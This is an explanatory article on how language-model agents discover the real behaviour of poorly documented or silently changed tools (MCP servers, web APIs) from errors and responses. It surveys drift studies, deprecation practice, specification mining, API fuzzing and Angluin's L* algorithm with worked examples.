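# How language-model agents learn unfamiliar or silently changed tools by trial calls and error feedback

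## What an agent knows about a tool and how that knowledge fails

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model pursues a goal by choosing actions, most of them calls to software tools. A tool is a function, web API or service that takes arguments from the model and returns a response. It might look up the weather, query a database or issue a refund. The model rarely has access to the tool's code, so it works from documentation, which here means everything the agent receives about the tool in advance. This includes a description in words and a schema, which specifies the tool's name, parameters and types in machine-readable form.

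Tool documentation is often incomplete, and developers rename parameters and change tools' behaviour after writing it. An agent can still learn what a tool does by calling it and reading the responses and errors. A call made to learn about the tool, rather than to complete the task, is a probe.

### One tool call from start to finish

In an invented shop API, the tool `create_order` has the description "Places an order for a user" and requires `user_id`, `item`, `quantity` and `delivery_date`. The tool `get_order` returns an order's status, and `list_orders` returns the orders that match a filter. According to the documentation, the status "confirmed" means the shop has received payment.

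*OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of poorly documented tools, defines a tool as t = {n, d, p, e}, where n is the name, d the documentation of its behaviour, p the parameters and e the executable function. The model receives n, d and p as text but never receives e, the only part that determines what a call does.

Suppose customer 4471 asks the shop's agent for two boxes of paper on 3 April 2027. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's guide for developers, divides the process into five steps, which in the shop would run as follows:

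1. The application sends the customer's request to the model together with the tool definitions, which become part of the model's context (the text from which it generates its output).
2. The model returns a structured call: the name `create_order` and the arguments `user_id` = "4471", `item` = "paper", `quantity` = 2 and `delivery_date` = "2027-04-03".
3. The application's own code runs the call and gets a response: order 88120, status "confirmed".
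4. The application sends that response back to the model.
5. The model either answers the customer or makes another call, perhaps to `get_order`.

The call is c = ⟨n, args⟩ and the response is r = e(args). The model generates its next output with both c and r in context, so a wrong r becomes a premise for everything after it.

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which agents discover and call tools offered by servers, the agent's software fetches tool definitions with one request, `tools/list`, and calls a tool with another, `tools/call`. Kim and Kang (2026) point out in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* that an ordinary call contains only the tool's name and the arguments. It doesn't identify the description the model used to form the call. If the server has moved to another version between the two requests, neither side has a built-in way to detect the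 mismatch.

Formal checks on the model's output do not close this gap. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes the arguments adhere to the schema, and recommends leaving it on. But that schema is the one in the prompt, so a valid call can still follow an incomplete or outdated schema.

### Documentation that never gave enough detail

In the shop's schema, `delivery_date` is a string and the description gives no format. The model has to guess between "2027-04-03", "03/04/2027" and "April 3", and the guess depends on what was common in its training data.

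Part of the trouble is that schemas cannot express every constraint on a tool's input. *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (fredericbarthelet, 2025), a proposal that MCP's maintainers have since adopted, gives the example of a flight-booking tool that accepts only future dates in the form dd/mm/yyyy. A JSON schema can specify the pattern of digits and slashes, but not that the date must be after today, because that depends on when the call runs.

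Developers also leave out constraints that a schema could include. Li (2026), in *SilentProbe*, audited 721,320 parameters in 2,501 published API descriptions and found that only 15.2% declared any constraint a machine could check. In 40.1% of the documents, at least one constraint appeared in prose but not in the schema. Li also sent deliberately faulty calls to live commercial services from 27 vendors. The services returned an error in all 111 cases where the schema encoded the constraint, but 44 of the 61 calls that violated a constraint stated only in prose failed without any error.

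MCP servers have the same weakness. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) examined 10,831 of them and found wrong parameter meanings in 3,449 and no description of the return value in 3,093. The wrong meanings are arguably worse than the missing descriptions, since a model has no reason to test a parameter whose description looks complete.

Better documentation would solve the problem with the shop's date field, but it would not be enough for every tool. Hallinan and colleagues distinguish documentation opacity, where someone could describe the behaviour but nobody has, from intrinsic opacity, where even the tool's creator cannot fully predict it. Their example of the latter is a search engine whose ranking logic has no short description. An agent can learn the details of such a tool only from experience.

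### Documentation that was right and went stale

Now the shop's developers rename `user_id` to `customer_id` and publish a new schema. An agent with the old schema in its prompt keeps sending `user_id`. That schema was accurate when someone copied it but is now out of date, and replacing it with the new one would make the agent's documentation accurate again.

An agent can end up with outdated information about a tool in several ordinary ways. One is caching. Model Context Protocol (2026) lets a server attach a lifetime to its list of tools, five minutes in the standard's example, and the agent's software may reuse the list until that time runs out or a notice of change arrives. Another is a partial edit to a tool's description. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) includes a test condition in which a description's examples still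 use legacy field names and so contradict the rest of the description.

Rollbacks cause the opposite mismatch, where the documentation is newer than the tool. Kim and Kang found a case in the MCP server for GitHub. When a request to create a repository omits the field `private`, version 1.4 creates a private repository, while version 1.3 creates a public one. A model working from the 1.4 description can correctly omit the field to get a private repository, but if the operator's infrastructure routes the call to a machine still running 1.3, the call becomes a request for a public one. Kim and Kang reproduced this with the released software, using a recorder in place of GitHub.

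### Unchanged documentation over changed behaviour

Finally, suppose the shop starts to set the status "confirmed" when an order arrives, before payment, but nobody edits the documentation. Even if the agent downloads the documentation again, it will still read that "confirmed" means payment has been received. *ToolContractGate* (2026) calls this semantic drift and distinguishes it from structural drift, in which a request uses an obsolete version or lacks a required field.

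Kim and Kang document real cases in which a tool's behavior changed but its description did not. Two releases of the reference MCP server for Git, the version-control program, have the same relevant description, yet the older one treats a certain argument as a command-line option and creates a file, while the newer one rejects the call. Two releases of DBHub, a database server, differ in whether a call can alter data in read-only mode. Both changes look like welcome security fixes, but they show that comparing descriptions, or fetching them again, cannot detect every change in a tool.

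### Loud failures and silent changes

Whether an agent can learn from a mismatch depends heavily on whether the mismatch produces an error. A loud failure is a failed call that returns an explicit error. In a silent change, the tool behaves differently, but calls still succeed and return plausible output. Any of the causes above can lead to either one, and each of the shop's problems can take either form.

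| Problem in the invented shop API | Loud form | Silent form |
|---|---|---|
| The date format is missing | "2027-04-03" brings the error "use dd/mm/yyyy" | "04/03/2027", meant as 3 April, books delivery for 4 March |
| `user_id` is now `customer_id` | `create_order` fails: "customer_id is required" | `list_orders` ignores the unknown filter `user_id` and returns every customer's orders |
| "confirmed" no longer implies payment | A later call to ship the order fails: "order not paid" | The agent tells the customer that the payment went through |

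Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, found that 10 of 15 public research APIs ignored at least one plausible but wrong filter name. These services reported success and returned the count for the unfiltered query.

Terms vary between papers. Dip and colleagues define a silent failure as a response with a success status whose content does not answer the request, with nothing in the response to mark it. This definition applies to a single response, whether or not the tool has changed, so it includes a filter that the server has ignored since its first release. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) distinguishes signalled from unsignalled failures and counts null, empty and truncated content as unsignalled, although an attentive reader could spot some of that. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues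 (2026) call a change silent when calls still succeed but the result differs. One of their examples is a software upgrade after which a program prints a priority level as 3 instead of `Priority.HIGH`. Release notes documented every change they studied, so "silent" in their paper means that the change causes no error, not that it was unannounced.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested both kinds of failure in one experiment. A timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter each gave the agent an error message, while a corrupted result kept its type and shape and differed only in content. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with a corrupted result.

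### What feedback can reveal

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Evolving Tools for Large Language Models*, write P_c for the set of tools described in the agent's collected documentation and P_s for the set that actually runs on the server. The two sets may differ in names, parameters, response formats or number of tools. The agent has P_c in its prompt but cannot see P_s directly, so it has to complete the task using error messages, responses and the task's outcome as feedback from the environment.

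In the shop example, the missing date format leaves P_c compatible with several different versions of P_s. The renamed parameter makes P_c false. The changed status fits the notation only if P_s covers the server's behaviour as well as its published interface. This reading is slightly wider than the original definition, which does not mention changes of meaning.

An error message is the most direct evidence because it arrives immediately and concerns a single call. Chen, Zhang and colleagues divide errors by the remedy they require. An invocation error means the name or arguments were wrong, so the agent should correct its call. A deprecation error means the call was right for a tool that no longer exists, so the agent should correct its documentation. In their test environment, the deprecation message gave the replacement tool's name and a sample argument, while one example of an invocation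 error gave only "some error in content". Real providers may give less help with deprecations. If the shop's server returns "unknown parameter" for `user_id`, the agent cannot tell from that message whether it misread its documentation or the documentation is out of date.

Some errors never reach the model. The current MCP standard, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), separates protocol errors, such as a call to an unknown tool, from tool execution errors, such as a date in the wrong format. The agent's software should pass execution errors to the model, but passing on protocol errors is optional. The model will therefore normally get usable feedback when a parameter is renamed, but may not when a tool is renamed. Earlier versions of the standard let servers report bad arguments as protocol errors too. As a result, fredericbarthelet reports, the coding tool Cursor would send a flight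 date in the past, receive no explanation, and repeat the identical request three times.

Even a clear error only identifies a value that the server rejected. It gives no information about values the server accepts, such as "04/03/2027".

A successful response can teach the agent which fields come back, in what format, and roughly how large the numbers are. An agent that expects a customer to have about three orders has reason to be suspicious if `list_orders` returns 900. Without such an expectation, a response is weak evidence that the server carried out the request as sent. Li observes that a query that matched nothing and a query that the server failed to interpret can both return a success code and a readable body. The faults that Dip and colleagues studied could not be detected from the response alone, only by sending further queries to the same API. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a test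 of long chains of tool calls, agents never reused the text of an explicit error as an argument in a later call, but they did carry plausible wrong values forward as if they were established facts.

The outcome of a task can reflect mistakes that no individual call exposed. Chen, Zhang and colleagues score the outcome in their experiments as 1 for success and −1 for failure, which they can do because they know the right answers. This score does not identify which of a dozen calls went wrong, or whether the fault lay in a tool or in the model's reasoning. Interpreting it requires the trajectory, the full record of the agent's reasoning, calls and responses in one attempt. Outside a benchmark, the agent may not learn the outcome until weeks later, when paper arrives on the wrong day, or may never learn it.

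### Learning in the prompt and learning in the weights

An agent can apply what it learns about a tool through changes to its weights, the numerical parameters set by training, or through changes to the text in its context. Adaptation at test time leaves the weights fixed and changes only the context, for instance by adding an error message, a corrected description or a note from an earlier attempt. This relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to follow new information and examples in its prompt without further training. For example, in the method of Hallinan and colleagues, a second language model reads trajectories and rewrites the tool descriptions, and the agent then tries again with the improved text.

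The alternative is to train the model to adapt. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on example trajectories, adjusting its weights so that it is more likely to produce similar ones. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself, and training adjusts the weights to make the actions that earned higher rewards more likely.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues used both the prompt and the weights. While working on a task, their model could call a tool named `UpdateTool` to add a description of a newly discovered tool to its own prompt, moving P_c closer to P_s. They then fine-tuned the model on its successful trajectories, including the errors and recoveries, and tested it on another set of altered tools that had appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. They wanted to train the weights to respond to feedback and leave the names of particular tools to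 the prompt. Comparison models fine-tuned only on tools that never changed did well until the server changed, then tended to keep following the outdated description in the prompt.

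## How often web APIs and tool servers change without notice

The models that kept following an outdated description would do little harm if tools rarely changed. Researchers have measured how often tools change, but they count different things. Some count only breaking changes, which may cause a call or program that used to work to fail. Others count any edit to a tool's description, or any difference in its responses. Their samples range from thousands of public web APIs to 59 tools on 16 MCP servers.

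### Breaking changes in web APIs

Developers complained about unannounced API changes long before language-model agents existed. The organisers of a 2011 survey of 130 developers reported that "APIs randomly change without warning" (quoted in Espinha, Zaidman and Gross, 2014, *Web API Growing Pains*).

Serbout and Pautasso (2024), in *How Many Web APIs Evolve Following Semantic Versioning?*, collected API descriptions that developers had committed to public GitHub repositories between 2015 and January 2024. The descriptions were written in OpenAPI, a standard machine-readable format. They kept 3,075 APIs that had at least ten valid commits, always used version numbers of the usual form (such as 2.1.0) and released at least one new version. A program compared each version with the one before and found 506,273 changes of 195 types.

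The researchers classified the types of change by hand. They counted a change as breaking if it could force existing clients to adapt, as when a path (the address of an operation) disappears. They labeled some types undecidable because their effect depends on how strict the client or server is. For example, when an API stops requiring an authentication header, a tolerant server ignores the header that old clients still send, but a strict one may reject it.

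About 30% of the changes were breaking, 36% non-breaking and 34% undecidable. Between 2,148 (70%) and 2,487 (81%) of the APIs had at least one breaking change in their recorded history, depending on how many of the undecidable changes were breaking.

These totals cover histories of different lengths, with about five version changes per API, so they do not give a yearly rate. The sample also favours APIs that developers were actively editing, since only 16,401 of the 270,578 APIs on GitHub had ten valid commits. A breaking new version does no immediate harm if the provider keeps the old one running, and comparing descriptions cannot show whether the provider did so.

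Many company agents will call internal services whose descriptions never appear on GitHub, and Serbout and Pautasso caution that their results may not apply to these private APIs. A company that controls both the agent and the API could coordinate changes better than a public provider, or it could change the API without notice because it has no outside customers.

### Which changes raise an error

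Software engineers defined "breaking" changes with ordinary programs in mind, and such changes do not always cause an obvious failure. When a response contains text instead of a number, a program that expects the number may crash, but a language model reads the text and continues.

| Change | What an outdated call gets | APIs that made the change, of the 3,075 in Serbout and Pautasso's sample |
|---|---|---|
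| Tool or path removed | An error | 1,211, counting only removals without prior deprecation |
| Tool or parameter renamed | An error for a tool or a required parameter; a server may ignore an optional parameter sent under its old name | No separate count, because a comparison registers a removal and an addition |
| New required field in the request | An error, if the server checks | 339 |
| Changed type of a request field | An error, if the server checks | 448 |
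| Changed type of a response field | No error | 714 |
| Required response field removed | No error | 409 |
| Changed meaning | No error | Not visible in a comparison of schemas |

Silent breaking changes are common. Nine of the 14 most frequent types of breaking change concern the response, and those nine make up 55% of all the breaking changes that Serbout and Pautasso counted. In most of these cases the server would still accept the old request, and the agent would have to notice that the response looked different.

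Renames and restructurings are easier to recover from, because the function survives in another form. According to *Web API Fragility* (2014), Dig and Johnson examined five cases in detail and found that over 80% of breaking changes were refactorings, which reorganise an interface without changing what it does. In *Characterization and Automatic Update of Deprecated Machine-Learning API Usages* (2020), Haryono, Thung and colleagues sorted 112 deprecated functions in three Python libraries by the edit each one required. Typical edits were renaming a function, as when PyTorch's `torch.gels` became `torch.lstsq`, or adding, removing or renaming a parameter. Unlike developers who use these code libraries, users of a web API usually can't stay on the old version.

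Changes of meaning include new defaults, such as the GitHub server's switch from public to private repositories. Kim and Kang found a similar switch in Microsoft's Azure MCP server. One test release enabled public network access when a call omitted the setting, and the next disabled it by default. Corrections can also cause problems. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen and colleagues include a Python upgrade that makes `sum()` more accurate, so its results no longer match totals stored in a ledger.

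### Changes in MCP servers

MCP servers are much newer than most web APIs, and their developers release new versions every few days. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) installed 604 releases of 39 server packages from January 2025 to September 2026 and requested the list of tools from each. Across 565 pairs of successive releases, tools' input schemas changed 1,197 times. In 580 of these changes (48%), all previously valid calls remained valid. In most of the others, at least some became invalid.

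Popular third-party servers changed far more than the official reference servers, with 1,110 schema changes in 228 release pairs against 87 in 337. Developers often edit a whole family of tools at once, so a single update can account for many of these changes. One server for automating mobile phones added two arguments to 37 tools. In another 807 cases, the schema stayed the same and only a description or title changed. The study did not examine responses, so "compatible" means only that the server should still accept the old call.

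In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) traced 515 servers through 9,273 published versions. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the tools in the first version and deprecated another 22.1%. The classification counts reworded descriptions, which were among the most common edits, as well as new tools and new optional parameters, so the 32.5% figure is not a rate of breakage. The servers' histories also cover different lengths of time.

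The same team tested remote servers listed on Smithery, a hosting platform, every week for three months. The share of working endpoints fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. The researchers attributed the decline mainly to failed deployments after incompatible updates. An agent would notice these failures immediately, because the endpoints returned errors such as "Bad Request" and "Internal Server Error".

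*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) tracked the official MCP registry, a public directory of servers, for 89 days up to 28 July 2026. Within 30 days, 11.9% of the registry's records had changed in some way, counting new version numbers, and 3.3% had a new description. Three quarters of the servers did not change during the 89 days, and the 5% that changed most often accounted for 61% of all changes.

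Daily or weekly drift rates are misleading because the same servers keep changing. The median rate in Bharti's data was 1.47% of servers a day, which would compound to 36% after 30 days if each change hit a different server. The true figure was a third of that. New servers were the least stable, with several times as many changes in their first week as in their tenth. The registry holds only a description of at most 100 characters for each server, so Bharti could not observe changes to the tools themselves.

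### The ProbeID census

Finding out whether a tool's responses have changed requires calling it again. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the team that built `UpdateTool`) did this in *ProbeID* while working on a method for checking that a tool still behaves like the one its users approved. They chose 18 published MCP servers that needed no access key and offered read-only tools. Two failed to start, leaving 16 servers with 59 tools for files, databases, weather, web search, documentation and similar tasks.

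The team fixed each server at an exact version and called every tool with a set of valid inputs three times. They sent the same inputs again after 1, 22, 25, 27, 34, 41, 48, 55, 62, 69 and 77 days. A program removed fields that always vary, such as timestamps and request numbers, then scored how much each response differed from the original on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1.

The three initial rounds showed how much each tool's responses normally varied. A search tool, for example, may rank its results differently on two calls in a row, which is noise rather than drift. If a tool had answered identically in all three rounds, any later change in its responses counted as drift. A noisier tool counted as drifted only if its responses changed more than they had between the initial rounds. After one day, 12 tools' responses had changed, but only four tools had drifted by this standard.

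By day 22 the number was seven, and the same seven tools were still different on day 77. The recorded version of every server stayed the same throughout. Chen and colleagues separate three causes:

- **New data.** Three tools on a weather server returned different current conditions, forecasts and air-quality readings. The forecast's score moved up and down between 0.48 and 0.71 with no trend.
- **A change in a service behind the tool.** A tool that recommends pages of Amazon Web Services documentation scored 0.10 after one day, 0.54 after 22 days and 1.00 from day 55 onwards. Two other tools on the same server did not change at all. The team attributes the drift to the documentation service that the tool queries, but could not identify what had changed there.
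- **Reinstallation.** Between the first two repeats, the team had to reinstall four servers and used the same version numbers as before. Three tools then worded their validation errors differently, with scores of 1.00, 1.00 and 0.80 that stayed constant afterwards. The servers rely on a shared toolkit that accepts any version of its validation library across two major releases, and the reinstallation fetched version 4.4.3. The team had not recorded which version was there before.

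The team excluded three other tools whose apparent drift came from the test setup. Two had only ever returned errors from a closed connection, and those errors differed. The third, which lists the folders a file server may access, changed after someone renamed a folder on the test machine. Excluding them is reasonable for a census of published servers, but an agent in use could meet a change like the third, since operators also rename folders.

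The responses of seven of the 59 tools (12%) changed within eleven weeks, but not all of these changes would mislead an agent. The weather tools worked as documented, and their output changed because the weather did. The reworded errors matter mainly to an agent or program that has learned to recognise the old wording. The documentation recommender is the closest to a tool whose behaviour changed unannounced, although its new recommendations may simply reflect new pages. Chen and colleagues found no sign of malice in any of the seven.

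The sample is also small, and the seven tools are on only four servers. The team chose reputable servers with read-only tools, so the sample provides little evidence about tools that write data or require an account. Ten of the 35 tools that gave stable answers returned an error to every input, so the team would have missed any change in their successful responses.

### Version numbers

Under semantic versioning, a version has three numbers, as in 2.1.0. Developers raise the first (major) for changes that break clients, the second (minor) for compatible additions and the third (patch) for compatible fixes. All 17 practitioners interviewed for *Microservice API Evolution in Practice* (2023) said they raise the version when they make a breaking change.

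In Serbout and Pautasso's data, however, the type of release gave almost no warning of breaking changes. About half of releases of each type contained at least one: 54% of major releases, 50% of minor releases and 51% of patch releases. Major upgrades contained 8% of breaking changes, while minor and patch upgrades contained 78%. Of the 2,148 APIs with at least one breaking change, 517 raised the major version every time.

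Both findings can be true. The seventeen interviewees are a small group and may be more careful than most developers. Developers can only signal the breaking changes they recognise, and someone who tightens a response format may see it as a bug fix. Serbout and Pautasso also rely on one comparison program and their own classification, which counts some changes as breaking that few clients would notice.

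### Deprecation notices

A provider can also warn users before it removes something. Yasmin, Tian and Yang (2020), in *A First Look at the Deprecation of RESTful APIs*, examined descriptions from a public directory of web APIs as it stood in October 2019. They found 251 versions that updated or removed an operation, a request parameter or part of a response. For 219 of these (87.3%), the previous version's description marked nothing as deprecated. The share of versions that made such changes without warning may be even higher, because the study counted a warning if any element was marked, even one that did not later change. However, 102 of the 133 APIs came from Microsoft's Azure, so the result largely reflects one company's habits.

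Notices, where they exist, often lack detail. Among 219 APIs with at least one deprecated element, 99 had suggested replacements for every affected operation and 73 had no suggested replacements. Only five ever had a removal date in their notices.

Most of these notices sit in documentation that an agent may have copied months ago. A warning inside the response would reach the agent when it calls the API, and two HTTP headers (extra fields attached to a web response) can carry one. `Deprecation` marks a resource as deprecated, and `Sunset` gives the date when it is due to stop working. Of the 219 APIs, Yasmin and colleagues found only three that warned callers in the response, and none of the three used either header. Jira had its own header, Kubernetes used an older general-purpose warning, and NBA Stats put the notice in an error message. The two headers were still being standardised at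 the time, so their use may have grown since. A header helps only if the software between the API and the model passes it on.

MCP has a similar gap in the protocol itself. Old and new versions have been in use side by side since a major revision in mid-2026, and *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026) reports that the specification sets no date for retiring the old ones.

### MCP's list_changed message

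An MCP server can send a message called `list_changed` when its set of tools changes, even during a session. The message does not describe the change, so the agent's software has to fetch the list again and work out what is different.

In a test by Ameur and colleagues, a server changed a file-reading tool during a session and then sent a `list_changed` message. The change removed a restriction and added an argument that sends data to a web address. With the official MCP toolkits for TypeScript and Python, the message reached the application only if its developer had written code to receive it. Vercel's AI toolkit gave no warning by default but has an optional check that flags any change to a tool.

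The evidence is weaker for finished products, because the team relied on source code or documentation. According to its documentation, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, refreshes its tools after a `list_changed` message. The team could not determine what Claude Desktop and Cursor do. The study also did not count how many servers send the message.

### Changes that none of these notices reports

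Each kind of notice covers only some changes, even when developers use it correctly.

| Change | Version number | `Deprecation` or `Sunset` header | `list_changed` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool renamed or removed | Can report it | Can report it | Can report it |
| New required parameter | Can report it | Only by marking the old operation as deprecated | Can report it |
| New response format | Can report it | Only by marking the old format as deprecated | Only if the tool publishes a schema for its output |
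| New behaviour under the same schema and description | Can report it | No | No |
| New version of a library the server depends on | No, if only the library changes | No | No, if the schema stays the same |
| New data or behaviour in a service behind the tool | No | No | No |

All seven tools that drifted in the ProbeID census fall in the last two rows. In these cases the server's developers had not released anything, so they had no reason to raise a version number or send a message, and they may not have known that the responses had changed. A rollback like the one in Kim and Kang's GitHub example can also go unnoticed.

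Ameur and colleagues also compared several rules for when an agent's software should ask the user to approve a tool again. Even the strictest, which requires approval after every edit to the tool's definition, missed a staged change in the tool's behaviour that left its schema unchanged.

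## Inferring software behaviour from outside before language models

When a tool changes without notice, an agent can learn about the change only from the tool's responses. Engineers faced the same problem long before language models, whenever they had to test or connect to software without a reliable specification. They wrote programs that infer a specification from the software's external behaviour, and for some of these programs they could prove what the result would be and how many calls the program would need.

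| Method | What goes in | What happens | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification mining | Recordings of programs that use an API | A program looks for recurring patterns of calls | Rules about the order of calls |
| Invariant detection | Recorded values of a program's variables | A program discards every candidate relation that a recording contradicts | Relations between values, such as x < y |
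| API fuzzing | A machine-readable description of an API | A program generates sequences of calls and builds on those that succeed | Working sequences and server errors |
| Protocol reverse engineering | Captured messages, or a live system that answers test messages | A program compares the messages, or works out the system's states from its answers | Message formats and a state machine |

### Rules learned from recorded runs

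Many APIs work only if the calls come in the right order. A program that accepts network connections, for example, has to call `socket`, `bind` and `listen` before `accept`. Ammons, Bodík and Larus (2002), in *Mining Specifications*, learned such rules from recordings of existing programs. They assumed that software in regular use is mostly correct, so common behaviour is a good guide to correct behaviour. Their system works in four steps:

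1. A tracer records each call with its arguments and return value.
2. A second program links calls that share a value. If `socket` returns 7 and `bind` then receives 7, `bind` depends on `socket`. An expert has to specify beforehand which arguments and return values can form such links.
3. A third program extracts short groups of linked calls and replaces the values with standard names, so that connection 7 and connection 10 look alike.
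4. A learning algorithm builds a state machine (a set of states joined by transitions, each labelled with a call) that can generate these groups. Finally, the system removes transitions that the recordings rarely use.

The team tested the system on a rule for copying and pasting in X11, the windowing system used on Unix. When the training data included every program, the system could not find the rule, because several programs broke it. The team then added 16 programs one at a time, and an expert inspected each recording that did not fit the rule learned so far. Only four recordings needed no inspection. The final state machine had six states and nine transitions and closely matched the written rule. Of the five programs that violated the rule, two had bugs and three used the mechanism for a legitimate purpose that the manual omitted.

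Recordings of correct use can never settle what the rule is. Someone who has seen `open, close`, then `open, read, close`, then `open, read, read, close` cannot tell whether the API allows any number of reads or at most two. In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved more generally that no method can identify every regular language (a set of sequences that a finite state machine can generate) from positive examples alone. Ammons and colleagues therefore used a learner that works well in practice but has no guarantee. Gabel and Su observe in *Testing Mined Specifications* (2012) that mining tools commonly infer false rules.

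Daikon, a tool by Michael Ernst and colleagues, learns relations between values instead of the order of calls. From recordings of the invented shop's `create_order`, it might infer that `quantity` is always at least 1, a real constraint. It might also infer that `quantity` never exceeds 40, just because no customer in the recordings bought more. Nimmer's *Automatic Generation and Checking of Program Specifications* (2002) combined this kind of inference with an automatic checker. An agent usually lacks the source code that such a checker would analyse, but it can test the supposed limit of 40 by trying to order 41.

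### Test sequences generated from an API description

Mining relies on calls that other programs happened to make. Fuzzing instead runs software on many automatically generated inputs to find failures. *RESTler* (Atlidakis, Godefroid and Polishchuk, 2019) is a fuzzer for web APIs that infers which calls have to come first.

RESTler starts from an OpenAPI description and looks for identifiers that one request produces and another consumes. In the shop, `create_order` returns an order number and `get_order` requires one, so RESTler would create an order before looking one up. It then builds longer and longer sequences:

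1. It takes each sequence that has worked so far and appends every request whose required identifiers are available from earlier responses.
2. It fills the remaining fields from a small dictionary. In the experiments, the dictionary for text contained only "sampleString" and the empty string.
3. It runs the new sequence and keeps it if the response has a success code. Otherwise it discards the sequence and never extends it.

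The researchers tested each idea on a small blog service with five request types, using sequences of up to three requests. When RESTler ignored the links between requests, it reached at most 130 lines of the service's code and missed a bug the team had planted. When it used the links but ignored the responses, it reached about 150 lines and found the bug, but needed more than 4,600 tests and 1,750 seconds. When it used both, it reached the same coverage and found the bug with fewer than 800 tests in 179 seconds.

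RESTler also found 28 new bugs in GitLab, a large platform for hosting code. One appeared only when RESTler created a project, added a branch, deleted the project and then quickly edited the branch. In five-hour runs, the search strategies found 22 different bugs between them. A random walk through possible requests found 21 of these and an exhaustive search of request sequences found 16, even though the random walk sometimes reached less of GitLab's code.

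RESTler checks only the status code of a response and counts only internal server errors as bugs. If `list_orders` ignored a renamed filter and returned every customer's orders, RESTler would record a success.

### State machines of network protocols

Reverse engineers try to recover an undocumented protocol's message format and its state machine, which determines what messages a system accepts at each point in a conversation. To find the format, a program can line up many captured messages and look for bytes that never change, bytes that give a length, and values copied from an earlier message. Captured traffic covers only the conversations that took place, so researchers often infer the state machine by sending test messages to a live system instead.

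In *Protocol State Fuzzing of TLS Implementations*, De Ruiter and Poll (2015) inferred the behaviour of nine implementations of TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. They wrote a harness that turned a short list of abstract messages into real ones, and a learning program used it to build a state machine for each implementation. The state machines had between 6 and 16 states, few enough for a person to inspect, and they revealed new security flaws in three of the implementations.

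In Java's implementation, data exchange could begin after the normal handshake or through a second path, in which both sides treated the connection as secure although anyone on the line could read it. After a security update, the researchers learned the state machine again and confirmed that the second path was gone. The same comparison could reveal a silent change in a tool if the change affects the responses included in the learned state machine.

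### Angluin's L* algorithm

Most methods for learning a state machine from a live system follow L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. A program called the learner knows which calls are possible but not how the system responds to them. It sends two kinds of question to a "teacher":

- **Membership query.** Does a given sequence belong to the language? For an API, this can mean: if the system starts afresh, does every call in the sequence succeed?
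- **Equivalence query.** Is a proposed state machine correct? If not, the teacher returns a counterexample, a sequence on which the proposal and the real system differ.

The learner records the answers in an observation table. Each row is a sequence of calls, and each column is a continuation from a set E. A cell contains 1 if the row's sequence followed by the column's continuation succeeds, and 0 if it fails. The table has a row for each sequence s in S, the set of sequences that represent the states found so far. It also has a row for each s·a, which is s followed by one more call a from the set of calls A.

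Two sequences with identical rows look like the same state. Before proposing a state machine, the learner makes sure that the table has two properties:

- **Closedness.** For every extension s·a, some sequence in S has the same row. If none does, the extension leads to an unknown state, and the learner adds it to S.
- **Consistency.** If row(s₁) = row(s₂) for two sequences in S, then row(s₁·a) = row(s₂·a) for every call a. If not, s₁ and s₂ only looked like the same state, and the learner adds a column that tells them apart.

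Each distinct row in S then becomes a state, and call a leads from row(s) to row(s·a).

### A worked example with a file API

An invented API has three calls, `open`, `read` and `close`, which all act on the same file. The file starts closed. `read` and `close` fail unless the file is open, and `open` fails if the file is already open.

1. S contains only the empty sequence, and the only column is the empty continuation. The empty sequence and `open` get 1, while `read` and `close` get 0. No sequence in S has the row 0, so the table isn't closed.
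2. The learner adds `read` to S and tests its three extensions, which all fail. The table is now closed and consistent, with two distinct rows. The resulting state machine predicts that `open` always works and that `read` and `close` never do.
3. The learner submits this proposal as an equivalence query. The teacher returns the counterexample `open, read`, which succeeds. The learner adds `open` and `open, read` to S and tests their extensions.
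4. The empty sequence and `open` now have the same row, 1. But a `read` fails after the empty sequence and succeeds after `open`, so the table is inconsistent. The learner adds a column for `read`.
5. The table is closed and consistent again, this time with three distinct rows. The teacher confirms the new state machine.

| Sequence | On its own | Followed by `read` | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calls (in S) | 1 | 0 | File closed |
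| `open` (in S) | 1 | 1 | File open |
| `open, read` (in S) | 1 | 1 | File open |
| `read` (in S) | 0 | 0 | A call has failed |
| `open, close` | 1 | 0 | File closed |
| `open, read, close` | 1 | 0 | File closed |
| `open, read, read` | 1 | 1 | File open |
| `close` | 0 | 0 | A call has failed |
| `open, open` | 0 | 0 | A call has failed |
| `open, read, open` | 0 | 0 | A call has failed |
| `read`, then any call | 0 | 0 | A call has failed |

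The learner needed 22 different membership queries and two equivalence queries. The model needs the state "a call has failed" only because membership queries have yes-or-no answers, since the file itself is only ever open or closed. Later versions of L* learn Mealy machines, which give an output for every call. A Mealy machine for this file would need only two states if a failed call leaves the file unchanged.

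### How many queries L* needs

L* needs at most n equivalence queries, where n is the number of states in the smallest correct machine, because each counterexample reveals at least one new state. The survey *Model Learning* (2019) gives an upper bound of O(kmn²) membership queries, where k is the number of possible calls and m is the length of the longest counterexample.

Rivest and Schapire later reduced the number. Worrell (2017), in *Exactly Learning Regular Languages with Membership and Equivalence Queries*, proves a bound for their version of

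(n + nk)·n + n log m.

The first term is the size of the table. Every sequence in S leads to a different state, so S has at most n members with nk extensions, and the table needs at most n columns. The second term comes from the counterexamples. The learner uses binary search to find where its proposal goes wrong on a counterexample, which takes about log m queries, instead of adding every prefix of the counterexample to S. For the file API, with n = 3, k = 3 and m = 2, the bound is 39.

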